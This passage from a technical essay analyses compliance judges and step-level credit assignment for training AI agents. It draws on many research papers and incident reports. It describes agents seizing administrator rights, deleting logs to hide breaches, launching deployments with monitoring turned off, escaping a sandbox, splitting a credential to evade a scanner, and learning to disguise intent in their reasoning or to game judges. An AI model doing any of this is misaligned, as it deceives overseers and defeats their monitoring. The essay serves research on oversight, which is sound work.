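To avoid this, a developer can take serious breaches out of the average and subtract a separate penalty for them. Adding up the penalties for all failed items penalizes the same act more than once when items overlap, as they do for the administrator route. Subtracting only the penalty for the most severe failed item counts the act once.

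### Rewarding a safe stop

With λ = 1.5, all six compliant attempts in the impossible task get an advantage of +0.58, including any that posted the wrong time and claimed success. Penalising false claims as well would separate those attempts from the honest ones, but an agent that stops and explains the problem would still score no better than one that runs out of steps while looking for a workaround. And once every attempt in the group avoids the penalties, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing more from the group. Impossible tasks therefore need a positive reward for stopping safely.

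Suppose a safe stop earns 0.5. Of the eight attempts, two take the administrator route, three claim success falsely and three stop safely. With λ = 1.5 and no separate penalty for false claims, the violators get an advantage of −1.44, the false claims −0.16 and the safe stops +1.12. The bonus also makes zeroing useful on impossible tasks, because the violators and false claims would earn 0 and get −0.77, while the safe stops would get +1.29. It also reduces the penalty needed to make breaking the rule worse than stopping, since any λ above 0.5 is enough.

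ExploitGym suggests that unwanted behaviour can cluster strongly on such tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks, out of 898, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up on any task and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods over time instead. The evaluation didn't reward stopping, so it can't show how much such a reward would have helped, but it suggests that the reward would matter most on a fairly small set of tasks.

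The drawback is that an agent may learn to stop when it should keep working. Suppose eight attempts at a hard but solvable task produce one success with a reward of 1, three failures with 0 and four immediate stops with 0.5. The success gets +1.89, the failures −1.13 and the stops +0.38. The four attempts that kept going averaged a reward of only 0.25, so training encourages the agent to quit. If it quits often enough, it no longer produces the occasional success that could teach it to solve the task. In general, stopping for a reward of $s$ beats trying when the chance of success is below $s$, which may be true of many useful tasks early in training.

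Item 4 of the illustrative rubric applies only after the permitted methods have failed, which reduces this risk. An agent that stops immediately earns no bonus because it hasn't tried them. But the judge needs information about which methods are permitted, and an agent could learn to try them only superficially before stopping.

Giving the bonus only on impossible tasks would be cleaner, if developers could identify them. ExploitGym's creators said that some of its tasks might be impossible, but the 198 are only the ones that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Treating all of them as impossible would reward agents for abandoning some tasks that a better model could finish. That would be a serious drawback for a company that considers persistence crucial for complex work. A developer can get more reliable labels by removing a required permission or file from a solvable task. The agent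 is then rewarded for succeeding on the intact version and for stopping on the broken one, so always stopping is a poor strategy.

### Where the penalty lands

Even when an attempt's total reward is right, the penalty also applies to actions that broke no rules. Suppose the administrator attempt has 40 steps. The agent reads the task, opens the site, writes the post, explores the machine and, at step 31, overwrites the security settings. With λ = 1.5, basic GRPO assigns an advantage of −1.73 to every token in all 40 steps, including the text of the post.

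Comparing each attempt with the others partly fixes this. All eight attempts open the site, and their advantages add up to zero, so the updates to that step roughly cancel. Only the two attempts that broke the rules overwrite the settings, so nothing offsets the penalty on that step. The same is true of anything else that only those two attempts did. If they explored the machine more thoroughly than the others, training discourages exploration, even though no rule forbade it. Long attempts make the problem worse because they diverge more and so share fewer steps on which the updates can cancel.

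Dong and colleagues addressed a similar problem in simulated navigation and grid worlds before anyone applied step-level rubrics to agents like these. Their rules can depend on the agent's whole history, such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass". The violation occurs at the lava, but touching the grass made the lava forbidden, so a penalty at the last step alone is hard to learn from.

The Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator encodes the rule with a language model and the agent's history with a sequence model. Training makes a rule's encoding more similar to those of histories that violate it, so the similarity predicts whether a violation has occurred. Another component then divides the cost of the violation among the earlier steps, according to how strongly each relates to the rule. Agents trained this way had violation rates up to 4.0 times lower than agents trained with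 the true cost function, at comparable reward. This is probably because the true cost appeared only at the moment of violation, while the translator also assigned cost to the steps leading up to it.

That warning has a drawback, because penalizing the agent for touching grass makes it cautious about an action the rules allow. For a software agent, the equivalent might be reading a configuration file, which often precedes a break-in but is usually harmless.

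### Learning step credit from whole-trajectory labels

TraCeS, the method that Low and colleagues propose, works without written rules. It learns from labels that say only whether a trajectory, or its first part, was still acceptable. A model called the violation estimator reads the trajectory step by step and predicts the probability that no violation has occurred yet. TraCeS writes this probability as a product with one factor per step:

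$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat{P}_t^{\Delta}, \qquad \tilde{C}_t = -\log \hat{P}_t^{\Delta}$$

Each factor $\hat{P}_t^{\Delta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the proportion of the previous probability that remains after step $t$. A factor near 1 means that the step adds little evidence of a violation. The negative logarithm of the factor is a cost $\tilde{C}_t$, which the training algorithm can add up over the trajectory.

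Suppose a trajectory has four steps with factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.99. Their product is about 0.096, so the trajectory has an estimated chance of roughly 10% of being free of violations. The four costs are about 0.01, 0.02, 2.30 and 0.01, so the third step accounts for 98% of the total.

The estimator finds the responsible step by comparing many trajectories. If a step is common in both acceptable and unacceptable ones, lowering its factor would make the predictions worse, so the factor stays near 1. Steps that appear mostly in unacceptable trajectories get low factors. Labels partway through a trajectory also narrow down where the violation happened. If a trajectory was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened somewhere between steps 21 and 40.

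Low and colleagues then require at least a share $d$ of trajectories to be acceptable, and set $d$ at 90%. They convert this into a limit on the average total cost, −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and use PPO-Lagrangian to adjust λ to meet it. The conversion errs on the strict side, so if the estimator is accurate, any policy that meets the cost limit also meets the 90% target. That target would be far too lenient for an agent that might seize administrator rights, because it allows one trajectory in ten to be unacceptable.

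In the experiments, simulated robots had to move quickly or circle an area while staying within speed limits or boundaries. Low and colleagues labeled a trajectory unacceptable once its total cost in the simulator passed 25, but hid the costs and the threshold from TraCeS. TraCeS's average cost ended below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same information exceeded the limit on seven. The estimated costs also tended to peak near the step where the true total crossed 25, so the labels did help locate violations.

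The safer behaviour sometimes lowered performance. On the HalfCheetah running task, TraCeS earned about 21% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian given the true costs. Its safety results are averages over eight training runs, and on some tasks the results varied enough that individual runs probably exceeded the limit. In a small test with 100 human-labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS violated the constraint less often than two competing methods.

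*TraCeS* assumes that violations, such as crashing or entering a forbidden region, are irreversible, so a trajectory that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable. This fits a compliance rubric that still counts a breach after the agent restores the original settings. But the estimator learns associations, so it could assign a cost to a harmless command that usually precedes a takeover. Low and colleagues describe the step costs as useful for control, not as a recovery of the true hidden costs. They did not test language-model agents, whose actions are far more varied than a simulated robot's movements.

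### Rubrics that score each step

A language model can also judge individual steps by their meaning, without needing thousands of labels to infer which steps were at fault. Several methods for training agents use rubrics to do this, but they mostly reward progress, and they differ in how they would treat a forbidden action that advances the task.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to answer questions that require several searches. The agents can only search or submit an answer. A rubric model writes three criteria for each step, scores the step from −1 to 1 on each, and averages the scores. It might mark down a search for the wrong person, a repeated search or an answer without enough evidence. ARCO gave the highest exact-match accuracy on all three question sets with both agent models. On HotpotQA with the larger agent, it reached 42.8%, compared with 41.0% for the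 best alternative.

But ARCO trains the rubric model so that the scores of all the steps add up to the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If an agent succeeded by breaking a rule, its steps would still have to total 1, so a score of −0.5 for the forbidden step would require the other steps to total 1.5. ARCO also credits each step with the scores of the steps after it, so the forbidden step would get credit for any later progress it made possible. Like the outcome grader's score, the total of the step scores doesn't reflect whether the agent broke a rule. Replacing the outcome with a reward that already includes a compliance penalty might fix this, but Tian and colleagues didn't try it.

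*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a weak agent may almost never succeed. Of the attempts sampled from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried useful information, such as evidence of progress. TRCA therefore gives a step positive credit for uncovering relevant evidence or completing part of the task, and negative credit for an invalid action. It gives an additional reward only when a step satisfies a condition for the first time, so the agent can't keep earning it by repeating itself. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, TRCA's scores were 6.0% to 12.6% higher than those of competing methods.

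TRCA defines an invalid action as one the environment can't parse or carry out. Overwriting the security settings in the social media task would not count as invalid, because the command worked. It might also earn credit for completing part of the task. A developer could add a negative category for forbidden actions, but would have to give it enough weight, since TRCA divides each category's credit by the number of items in it. If the category had ten items, a single breach would incur a tenth of its total penalty.

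DRACO comes closest to penalising forbidden actions. Its judge reads the finished trajectory, marks each rubric item as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps that decided the verdict. The quality of step $j$ is the share of items citing it that the agent passed, $Q_j = p_j/(p_j + f_j)$. A step that no item cites gets the average quality of the cited ones. DRACO then redistributes the trajectory's advantage $A$:

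$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

$n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $N$ is the number in all steps. The weight $w_j$ equals $Q_j$ if the trajectory scored at or above its group's average and $1 - Q_j$ if it scored below. The weights keep the trajectory's total training signal the same but give most of it to the good steps when the trajectory is rewarded and to the bad steps when it is penalized.

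Suppose a trajectory has four steps of equal length, and the judge faults only the third, which leaks a password. If the trajectory's advantage is −1.73, basic GRPO gives each step −1.73, while DRACO gives the leak −6.93 and the other three steps zero, as a compliance penalty should. If the advantage is +1.73, DRACO gives the three good steps +2.31 each and the leak zero. Training then doesn't encourage the leak, but it doesn't discourage it either, because DRACO never reverses the sign of the trajectory's advantage.

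DRACO can train an agent not to leak the password even when every attempt in the group leaks it. A single compliance score would be the same for all of them and so give no signal. But if the attempts differ on other items, some will fall below average. DRACO concentrates the negative advantage of those attempts on the leak and does not reinforce the leak in the rest.

Gandhi and colleagues tested DRACO on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which agents do chores such as approving payment requests. Training with DRACO raised task success from 69.4% to 85.3%. Success reached 82.1% without step-level credit and 80.0% with training on the outcome alone. With a fixed rubric instead of one tailored to each task, step-level credit added only 0.8 points, because the agent soon passed nearly every item in the fixed rubric and left few failures to trace to particular steps.

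Two items in that fixed rubric, "Protects secret values" and "Uses allowed tools only", concern conduct. Before training, the model failed the first in 81.8% of attempts and the second in 2.8%. The pass rate for protecting secrets rose early in training, and step-level credit helped most clearly on this item. This is some direct evidence that rubric rewards can improve compliance. However, the judge that measured the improvement also set the reward, so the agent may partly have learned what the judge accepts. Gandhi and colleagues also did not check whether the judge cited the right steps, and a typical step's quality depended on a single verdict.

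| Method | What lowers a step's credit | Likely effect on a forbidden step that helps the agent succeed |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | Association with trajectories labelled unacceptable | A cost, if the labels count it as a violation |
| ARCO | Poor scores on criteria for a useful search or answer | Probably positive credit |
| TRCA | Actions that the environment can't carry out | No penalty, and possibly positive credit |
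| DRACO | Failed rubric items that cite the step | A penalty in a below-average trajectory, and at best zero in an above-average one |

TraCeS can penalise a step in an otherwise successful trajectory because its training algorithm estimates reward and cost separately. A developer could do something similar with a language-model judge by subtracting a penalty only at the step the judge cites. If a successful trajectory that breaks a rule has an advantage of +1.73 and the penalty is 3, the takeover step gets −1.27 and every other step keeps +1.73. The exploration that uncovered the browser's privileges also keeps +1.73, even though it contributed to the reward only by making the takeover possible. Training would therefore make the agent better at finding opportunities to break the rules, and only the penalty on the takeover step would discourage it from using them.

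It is probably better to set λ above 1, so that the whole attempt loses more reward than it gains, and then use a method like DRACO's to concentrate the negative advantage on the takeover. Training would then do little or nothing to reinforce or discourage the exploration. None of these four methods' experiments tested that combination on tasks where success required breaking a rule.

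## What the judge can see, including the model's reasoning

A judge can penalize the right step only if it has evidence of that step. The log may not record everything the agent does in its environment, and the judge may not receive everything in the log, so some violations may never reach the judge. A more capable judge would miss them too, because the evidence would still be missing. Developers also have to decide whether to show the judge the agent's chain of thought.

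### Where violations disappear

A log usually contains the agent's tool calls and the text they returned. Suppose the agent in the social media task runs a maintenance script that came with the site. The script sets the "updated" time, but also resets the time on 40 other people's posts, and prints "done". The log shows only the command and "done", so the judge has no reason to fail the agent for changing other people's posts. Comparing the database before and after the script ran would reveal the damage.

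The gap between what happens and what the judge can see grows when an agent starts other programs or agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

A complete log may still be too long for the judge, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose a trajectory has 600,000 tokens and the judge can take 200,000. If the developer keeps the first and last 100,000, the judge sees the task, the opening steps and the final report, but not a takeover halfway through. Agents have the same limit, and on long tasks they summarise their earlier work to free up space. A judge given only the agent's latest context sees the agent's own summary instead of the original tool calls.

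In frontier reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI deals with this by having a reviewer model check the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A trajectory judge could likewise score each stretch of work before the agent compresses it.

But a judge that reads the log in pieces can miss a violation that spans several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got a credential past a security scanner by splitting it into two fragments and reassembling them later. A judge that saw the fragments in separate excerpts might find nothing wrong with either. It would also miss that the model had ignored an instruction to stop if the instruction was in one excerpt and the next tool call was in another. To prevent this, each excerpt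 can come with the constraints, any later messages that changed them, and notes on what happened before. Or the judge can search the whole log, as OpenAI's investigating agents do when they read across an agent's context windows.

Sometimes the judge can see the decisive step but not the rule. In another case from the same post, a user told a model working on a public benchmark to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got around the sandbox restrictions that blocked access and followed the benchmark's own instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub. A judge whose prompt contained only the benchmark's instructions would count the public submission as obedience, although it might still flag the sandbox escape.

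General instructions can leave a similar gap. The reviewer in Codex was already supposed to block attempts to circumvent security measures, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since given it specific instructions about misalignment monitoring.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that makes itself administrator can often edit files on the same machine, including any log stored there. If editing the log avoids the penalty, training will reinforce it. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the impossible task, with λ = 1.5 and no bonus for stopping, suppose the agent makes itself administrator in two attempts and also deletes the evidence in one of them. The attempt with the deleted evidence keeps its reward of 1, the other violating attempt gets −0.5, and the six compliant attempts get 0. Their advantages are +2.40, −1.44 and −0.16 each, respectively. Without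 a judge, both violating attempts would have received an advantage of +1.73. A judge that relies on an editable log therefore discourages open rule-breaking but reinforces concealed rule-breaking more strongly than having no judge would.

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) similarly conclude that, in audits generally, agents hide violations better when stronger auditing fails to deter them. They find that even rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which of its attempts at a task the developer will audit. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to either make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

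These are theoretical results about agents that understand the scoring rules, not measurements of trained models. But Gans and Holden cite the finding that some agents in the Hugging Face incident developed ways to make a record of their commands appear to show actions other than the ones they took.

It is safer for a system outside the sandbox to copy each tool call and result as it passes between the model and the environment, then store the copy where the agent can't write to it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof transcripts, and The Indian Express gives write-once storage accounts as one way to keep them. A tamper-proof transcript can still lack events that the system failed to record. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI therefore has an automated investigator compare the transcript with network logs and other telemetry. An outgoing connection that matches no tool call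 would suggest that the transcript is incomplete.

### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

The main argument for showing the judge the chain of thought is that the same action can be an accident or a deliberate breach. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model's shell commands kept hanging, so it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it ran. It is hard to tell from the tool call alone whether the model knew it might destroy other work or hadn't thought about it, but the model's reasoning might show which.

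Reasoning can also help a judge notice a step that looks innocent in a long log. The model that split the credential wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get around the scanner. OpenAI considers a model more "monitorable" when it states its intention to cheat, meaning that a monitor can detect its misbehaviour more reliably.

The argument against showing the judge the model's reasoning is that a reward changes everything the model writes, including that reasoning. Suppose a judge subtracts 1.5 for a deliberate breach and 0.5 for an accidental one. Two of the eight attempts take the administrator route. In one, the agent writes in its reasoning that it is about to give itself rights it shouldn't have. In the other, it describes the same change as a routine repair, and the judge accepts this as an honest mistake. The first attempt scores −0.5, the second scores +0.5, and the six compliant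 attempts score 0. Their advantages are −2, +2 and 0, respectively.

Both agents did the same thing, but training discourages one attempt and reinforces the other, so the model learns to describe takeovers as routine repairs. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" had a similar effect, leaving most of the misbehaviour in place and leading the model to hide its intent. Monitors that rely on the same reasoning as the judge would also lose evidence.

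How much this should worry developers depends partly on how easily models can alter their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to follow rules in their chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the models in an accompanying study succeeded less than 10% of the time, but 37.8% to 69.3% of the time when the rules applied to their final output. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid "XOR", noticed that it had used the word, and then used it four more times.

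This is reassuring about a model that decides on the spot to disguise its reasoning, but less so about training, which can change how a model reasons over many updates without the model ever deciding to hide anything. Models' ability to control their reasoning also may not stay low. The accompanying study found that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on text that other models generated. The findings may be compatible, since they could reflect different kinds of training.

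The later work also found that base models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning when they predict text better or have certain changes in architecture. A monitor has less to read when a model doesn't need to write down its plan. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale.

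### Training runs that graded reasoning by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had been reading chains of thought by mistake. It discovered this after building an automated detection system and scanning earlier training runs. The fullest list of affected models comes from *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a secondhand summary on the community site Skool, so it deserves some caution. It lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4.

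Redwood Research, which saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and discussed it with OpenAI staff, writes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its review doesn't specify what the graders rewarded or penalised. This matters because a model's admission that it broke a rule is much more likely to affect the score from a compliance judge than the score from a grader of writing style. If the affected grader scored style and the accident did no harm, that would be weak evidence about compliance judges.

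OpenAI looked for damage by comparing the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that couldn't, and found no readily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected parts of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

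OpenAI had publicly released much of its monitorability test suite two weeks earlier (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). The metric, g-mean², multiplies two rates: how often a monitor detects a property when it is present, and how often it reports nothing when the property is absent. If both rates are 90%, the monitor scores 0.81, while a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

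OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied reward pressure to chains of thought, for example to make them sound more confident. With the amounts of training it tried, this pressure did not substantially change the properties it studied. All but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in the training of any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its reservations were about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts.

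The review gives an example of how a small effect could matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal, and the grader lowers the score only in those trajectories. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

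In this example, the penalty would affect 0.1% of 1.5%, or 0.0015%, of all trajectories. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Even the lower figure could represent a lot of training. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the review suggests it might, the penalised trajectories would contain about 150 million. Redwood argues that even a tiny fraction of frontier training could exceed the amount in almost all research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. Correcting the error weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, since OpenAI hasn't published the size of its runs.

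Redwood also assumes that a small effect on the reward produces a proportionally small change in the model, which would not hold under GRPO. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth earns 0.99 because of something in its reasoning, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had earned 0. Redwood asked for the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, relative to the overall spread of rewards. For an algorithm like GRPO, OpenAI would also need to report how often the reasoning alone made scores differ within a group.

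Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other concerning things. Even if it did, Redwood thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The larger loss would be early evidence of misalignment, and the problem could spread to later models trained partly on the model's outputs. Redwood also says OpenAI's post is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes that the company reported its evidence selectively.

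Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research notes that graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That share is more than five times the figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the comparison is rough because the training runs may differ in size and the graders in purpose. Two leading developers made the same mistake in several models, so developers who intend to hide the reasoning need an automatic check that the training system hides it.

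### Separate graders and monitors

OpenAI's current answer to the dispute is to treat graders and monitors differently. Its September guidelines advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports. In the monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the reviewer model reads the chain of thought with the same context the agent had when it acted, but its warnings don't lower the attempt's reward.

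OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It had no misalignment monitors running on the cybersecurity evaluations where the July incident began.

This separation reduces but doesn't eliminate the pressure on a model to disguise its reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewarding or penalising a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, even if the grader never reads it. A judge that penalises only forbidden actions might therefore make a model less likely to write about them. Redwood thinks this spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

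Monitors can also influence training indirectly, because OpenAI considers the trend in their flags when it decides whether to modify a run. If OpenAI repeatedly modified training until the flags declined, it could end up selecting models whose reasoning no longer triggers the monitors. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every attempt, because a company makes far fewer of these decisions than a model makes attempts.

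How much the compliance judge needs to see the model's reasoning depends on the rule. The tool calls alone show whether an agent exceeded its account's permissions or kept working after a stop instruction. Without the reasoning, the judge can also tell that a final report contradicts the tool results, but not whether the agent lied or misread them. Rubric items that depend on what the agent knew must rely on visible signs, such as whether the agent opened the page that contained the rule.

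Deliberate and accidental breaches will then often receive the same penalty. That is tolerable for serious breaches, since an agent should learn to avoid destroying data by accident as well as on purpose. For smaller mistakes, the judge can still assign a lower severity when the agent reverses and reports the breach, because both actions are visible in the log. Some actions also reveal their purpose even when the judge can't see the model's reasoning. For example, splitting a credential so that a scanner won't recognise it is hard to explain innocently.

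Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward loses the most information in the early stages of a violation. An agent that opens a configuration file may be diagnosing an error or looking for a way out of its sandbox, and the tool call is the same in both cases. A monitor that reads the reasoning may tell which it is, but under OpenAI's guidelines that finding can't affect the attempt's reward. Developers can use it to fix the task, or to write a rubric item about visible behaviour that distinguishes the two cases, such as trying addresses unrelated to the error. If no visible behaviour distinguishes them, the judge has to penalise both agents or neither.

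## Judge error and what it does to training

A judge can have the whole log and still reach the wrong verdict. It can miss a violation, which leaves the attempt's reward unchanged, or raise a false alarm, which lowers the reward for a compliant attempt. Recall, $r$, is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of compliant attempts that it wrongly reports as violations. In research on math and code graders, "false positive" often means a bad answer that the grader accepts, which corresponds to a missed violation here.

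Some errors are random, so a judge might not repeat them if it read the same trajectory again. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Scale AI's production judge three identical copies of one piece of office work, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Other errors recur on the same kind of case. For example, a judge might fail every agent that opens a configuration file, even if the reason is harmless.

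Running a judge several times reveals only its random errors, because a judge that misses the same violation every time would still show perfect agreement between runs. Ding found that tailored rubrics raised this agreement from 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

A wrong verdict in a benchmark only makes the agent's score inaccurate, but in training the model adapts to the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes. Random errors partly cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but recurring errors keep pushing it the same way. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a small model's score on a question-answering test stayed near 5% for about 400 training steps, then jumped to about 95% within a few hundred more. The model appeared to have learned to exploit the judge rather than to give better answers.

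### The penalty a fallible judge needs

Suppose that breaking a rule raises an attempt's average task reward from $b$ to $b + g$. The judge reports a violating attempt with probability $r$ and a compliant one with probability $f$, and each report costs λ. The average rewards are

$$\text{compliant: } b - \lambda f \qquad\qquad \text{violating: } b + g - \lambda r$$

Compliance therefore pays on average when

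$$\lambda (r - f) > g$$

On the impossible social media task, only the administrator route succeeds, so $g$ is 1. λ must then exceed 1 with a perfect judge, and 1/0.77, or about 1.30, with a judge that has 80% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. In the solvable version, breaking the rule raises the chance of success from one in three to certainty, so $g$ is 2/3 and λ must exceed 0.87 with the same imperfect judge.

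False alarms raise the required penalty because they make compliance less rewarding. If the judge reports compliant and violating attempts equally often, no penalty is large enough. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result for GRPO with a fallible right-or-wrong grader. The gap in average advantage between good and bad answers is proportional to $r - f$, known as Youden's index, and training favours the bad answers if the index is negative. A compliance penalty also needs a positive index, and it must be large enough to outweigh $g$.

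The condition compares average rewards, so it gives the right sign for algorithms that subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, such as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so a larger λ may not make up for low recall. Suppose one of eight attempts at the impossible task breaks the rule and the judge raises no false alarms. For any λ above 1, the violating attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 if the judge catches it and +2.65 if the judge misses it. With 40% recall, its average advantage is +0.53, even when λ is 3 and its average reward is below that of the compliant attempts. When violations are this rare, the judge has to catch more than half of them for their average advantage to be negative.

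### Why most reports can be wrong

Suppose 2% of trajectories contain a violation. Out of 10,000 trajectories, the judge above correctly reports 160 of the 200 violations. It also wrongly reports 3% of the 9,800 compliant trajectories, which is 294. Only 160 of its 454 reports, or about 35%, are correct.

The judge can still deter violations, because it penalizes 80% of attempts that break a rule and 3% of those that comply. But nearly two-thirds of its penalties fall on compliant attempts. If eight attempts all comply and succeed, there is about a 22% chance that the judge wrongly reports at least one. If it reports exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, however small λ is, even though the group should have produced no training signal.

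The proportion of wrong reports also grows as training makes violations rarer. If violations fall to 0.2% of trajectories, only about 5% of the same judge's reports are correct. A developer who tracked these reports would see the apparent violation rate level off near 3% even if the agent stopped breaking rules.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which compares a judge with human reviewers on transaction agents in real use, recommends correcting for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

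$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, the judge reports 4.54% of trajectories, and (0.0454 − 0.03)/0.77 gives the true rate of 2%. The correction works only for the total and can't identify which 294 reports were wrong.

### How accurate judges are on agent trajectories

*Catching One in Five* describes AgentRewardBench, from 2025, as the first benchmark of language-model judges on agent trajectories. The benchmark used expert-reviewed web-agent runs, and no judge was best everywhere. Later tests cover more kinds of agent, but few measure compliance with rules.

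*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. The trajectories in each pair are attempts at the same task, and the judge picks the better one, so guessing would score 50%. Each language-model judge compared every pair twice, once in each order. The best judge overall, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% across seven categories.

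In the safety category, the agent should refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Judges' accuracy in this category ranged from 40.69% to 84.80%, and GPT-5 scored highest. Qwen-Plus scored only 55.88%, so a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles safety. The category has just 51 pairs, which gives GPT-5's score a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Today's strongest models may also do better. Picking the better of two trajectories is easier in one respect than a compliance judge's usual job of scoring one, because the judge can compare them. Wang and colleagues expect judges to be less reliable when they score a single trajectory.

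Two of the recurring judge errors matter for compliance. Judges often overlooked a violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns. When the user changed a request partway through, weaker judges tended to reward agents for completing the original plan. Such a judge might pass an agent that finished its task after the user told it to stop.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 rules for a simulated flight-booking assistant and checked 16 of them with code. The other four depended on meaning, so a language model helped to judge them. The judge reported violations in 77% of the instances that people also labelled, while the people found violations in 20%. It missed four violations and raised 121 false alarms, for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of about 73%. For the rule requiring explicit confirmation, every violation it reported was a false alarm.

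These verdicts went into the reward of a second model, which played a customer and tried to get the assistant to break rules. In one set of runs, three of the four rules that the judge scored accounted for 79% to 84% of all violations counted. Mishra and colleagues later re-scored their results entirely with code.

Accuracy can also vary with the setting. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked a judge on 855 cases from agents that keep memories of earlier tasks. The judge's false-positive rate was about 1% on cases based on Enron data but about 29% on synthetic cases set in a registrar's office, where it wrongly flagged normal professional work as violations. Across all the cases, it caught 98% of confidentiality violations with a 12% false-positive rate, and 86% of authorization violations with a 3% false-positive rate.

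High recall means little without the false-positive rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, producing 400 trajectories with known labels. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. But its input was the same for the clean runs, so it flagged those equally often and its $r - f$ was zero. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. This is encouraging, although scripted faults in a simulation are probably easier to spot than violations by a capable agent.

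The table applies the condition above to these figures, with $g = 1$.

| Judge and cases | Recall | False-positive rate | λ must exceed | Correct reports if 2% of trajectories contain a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge | 80% | 3% | 1.30 | 35% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, authorization | 86% | 3% | 1.21 | 35% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, confidentiality | 98% | 12% | 1.16 | 14% |
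| Mohammadi, final reply only, faults that changed the outcome | 84% | 45% | 2.54 | 4% |
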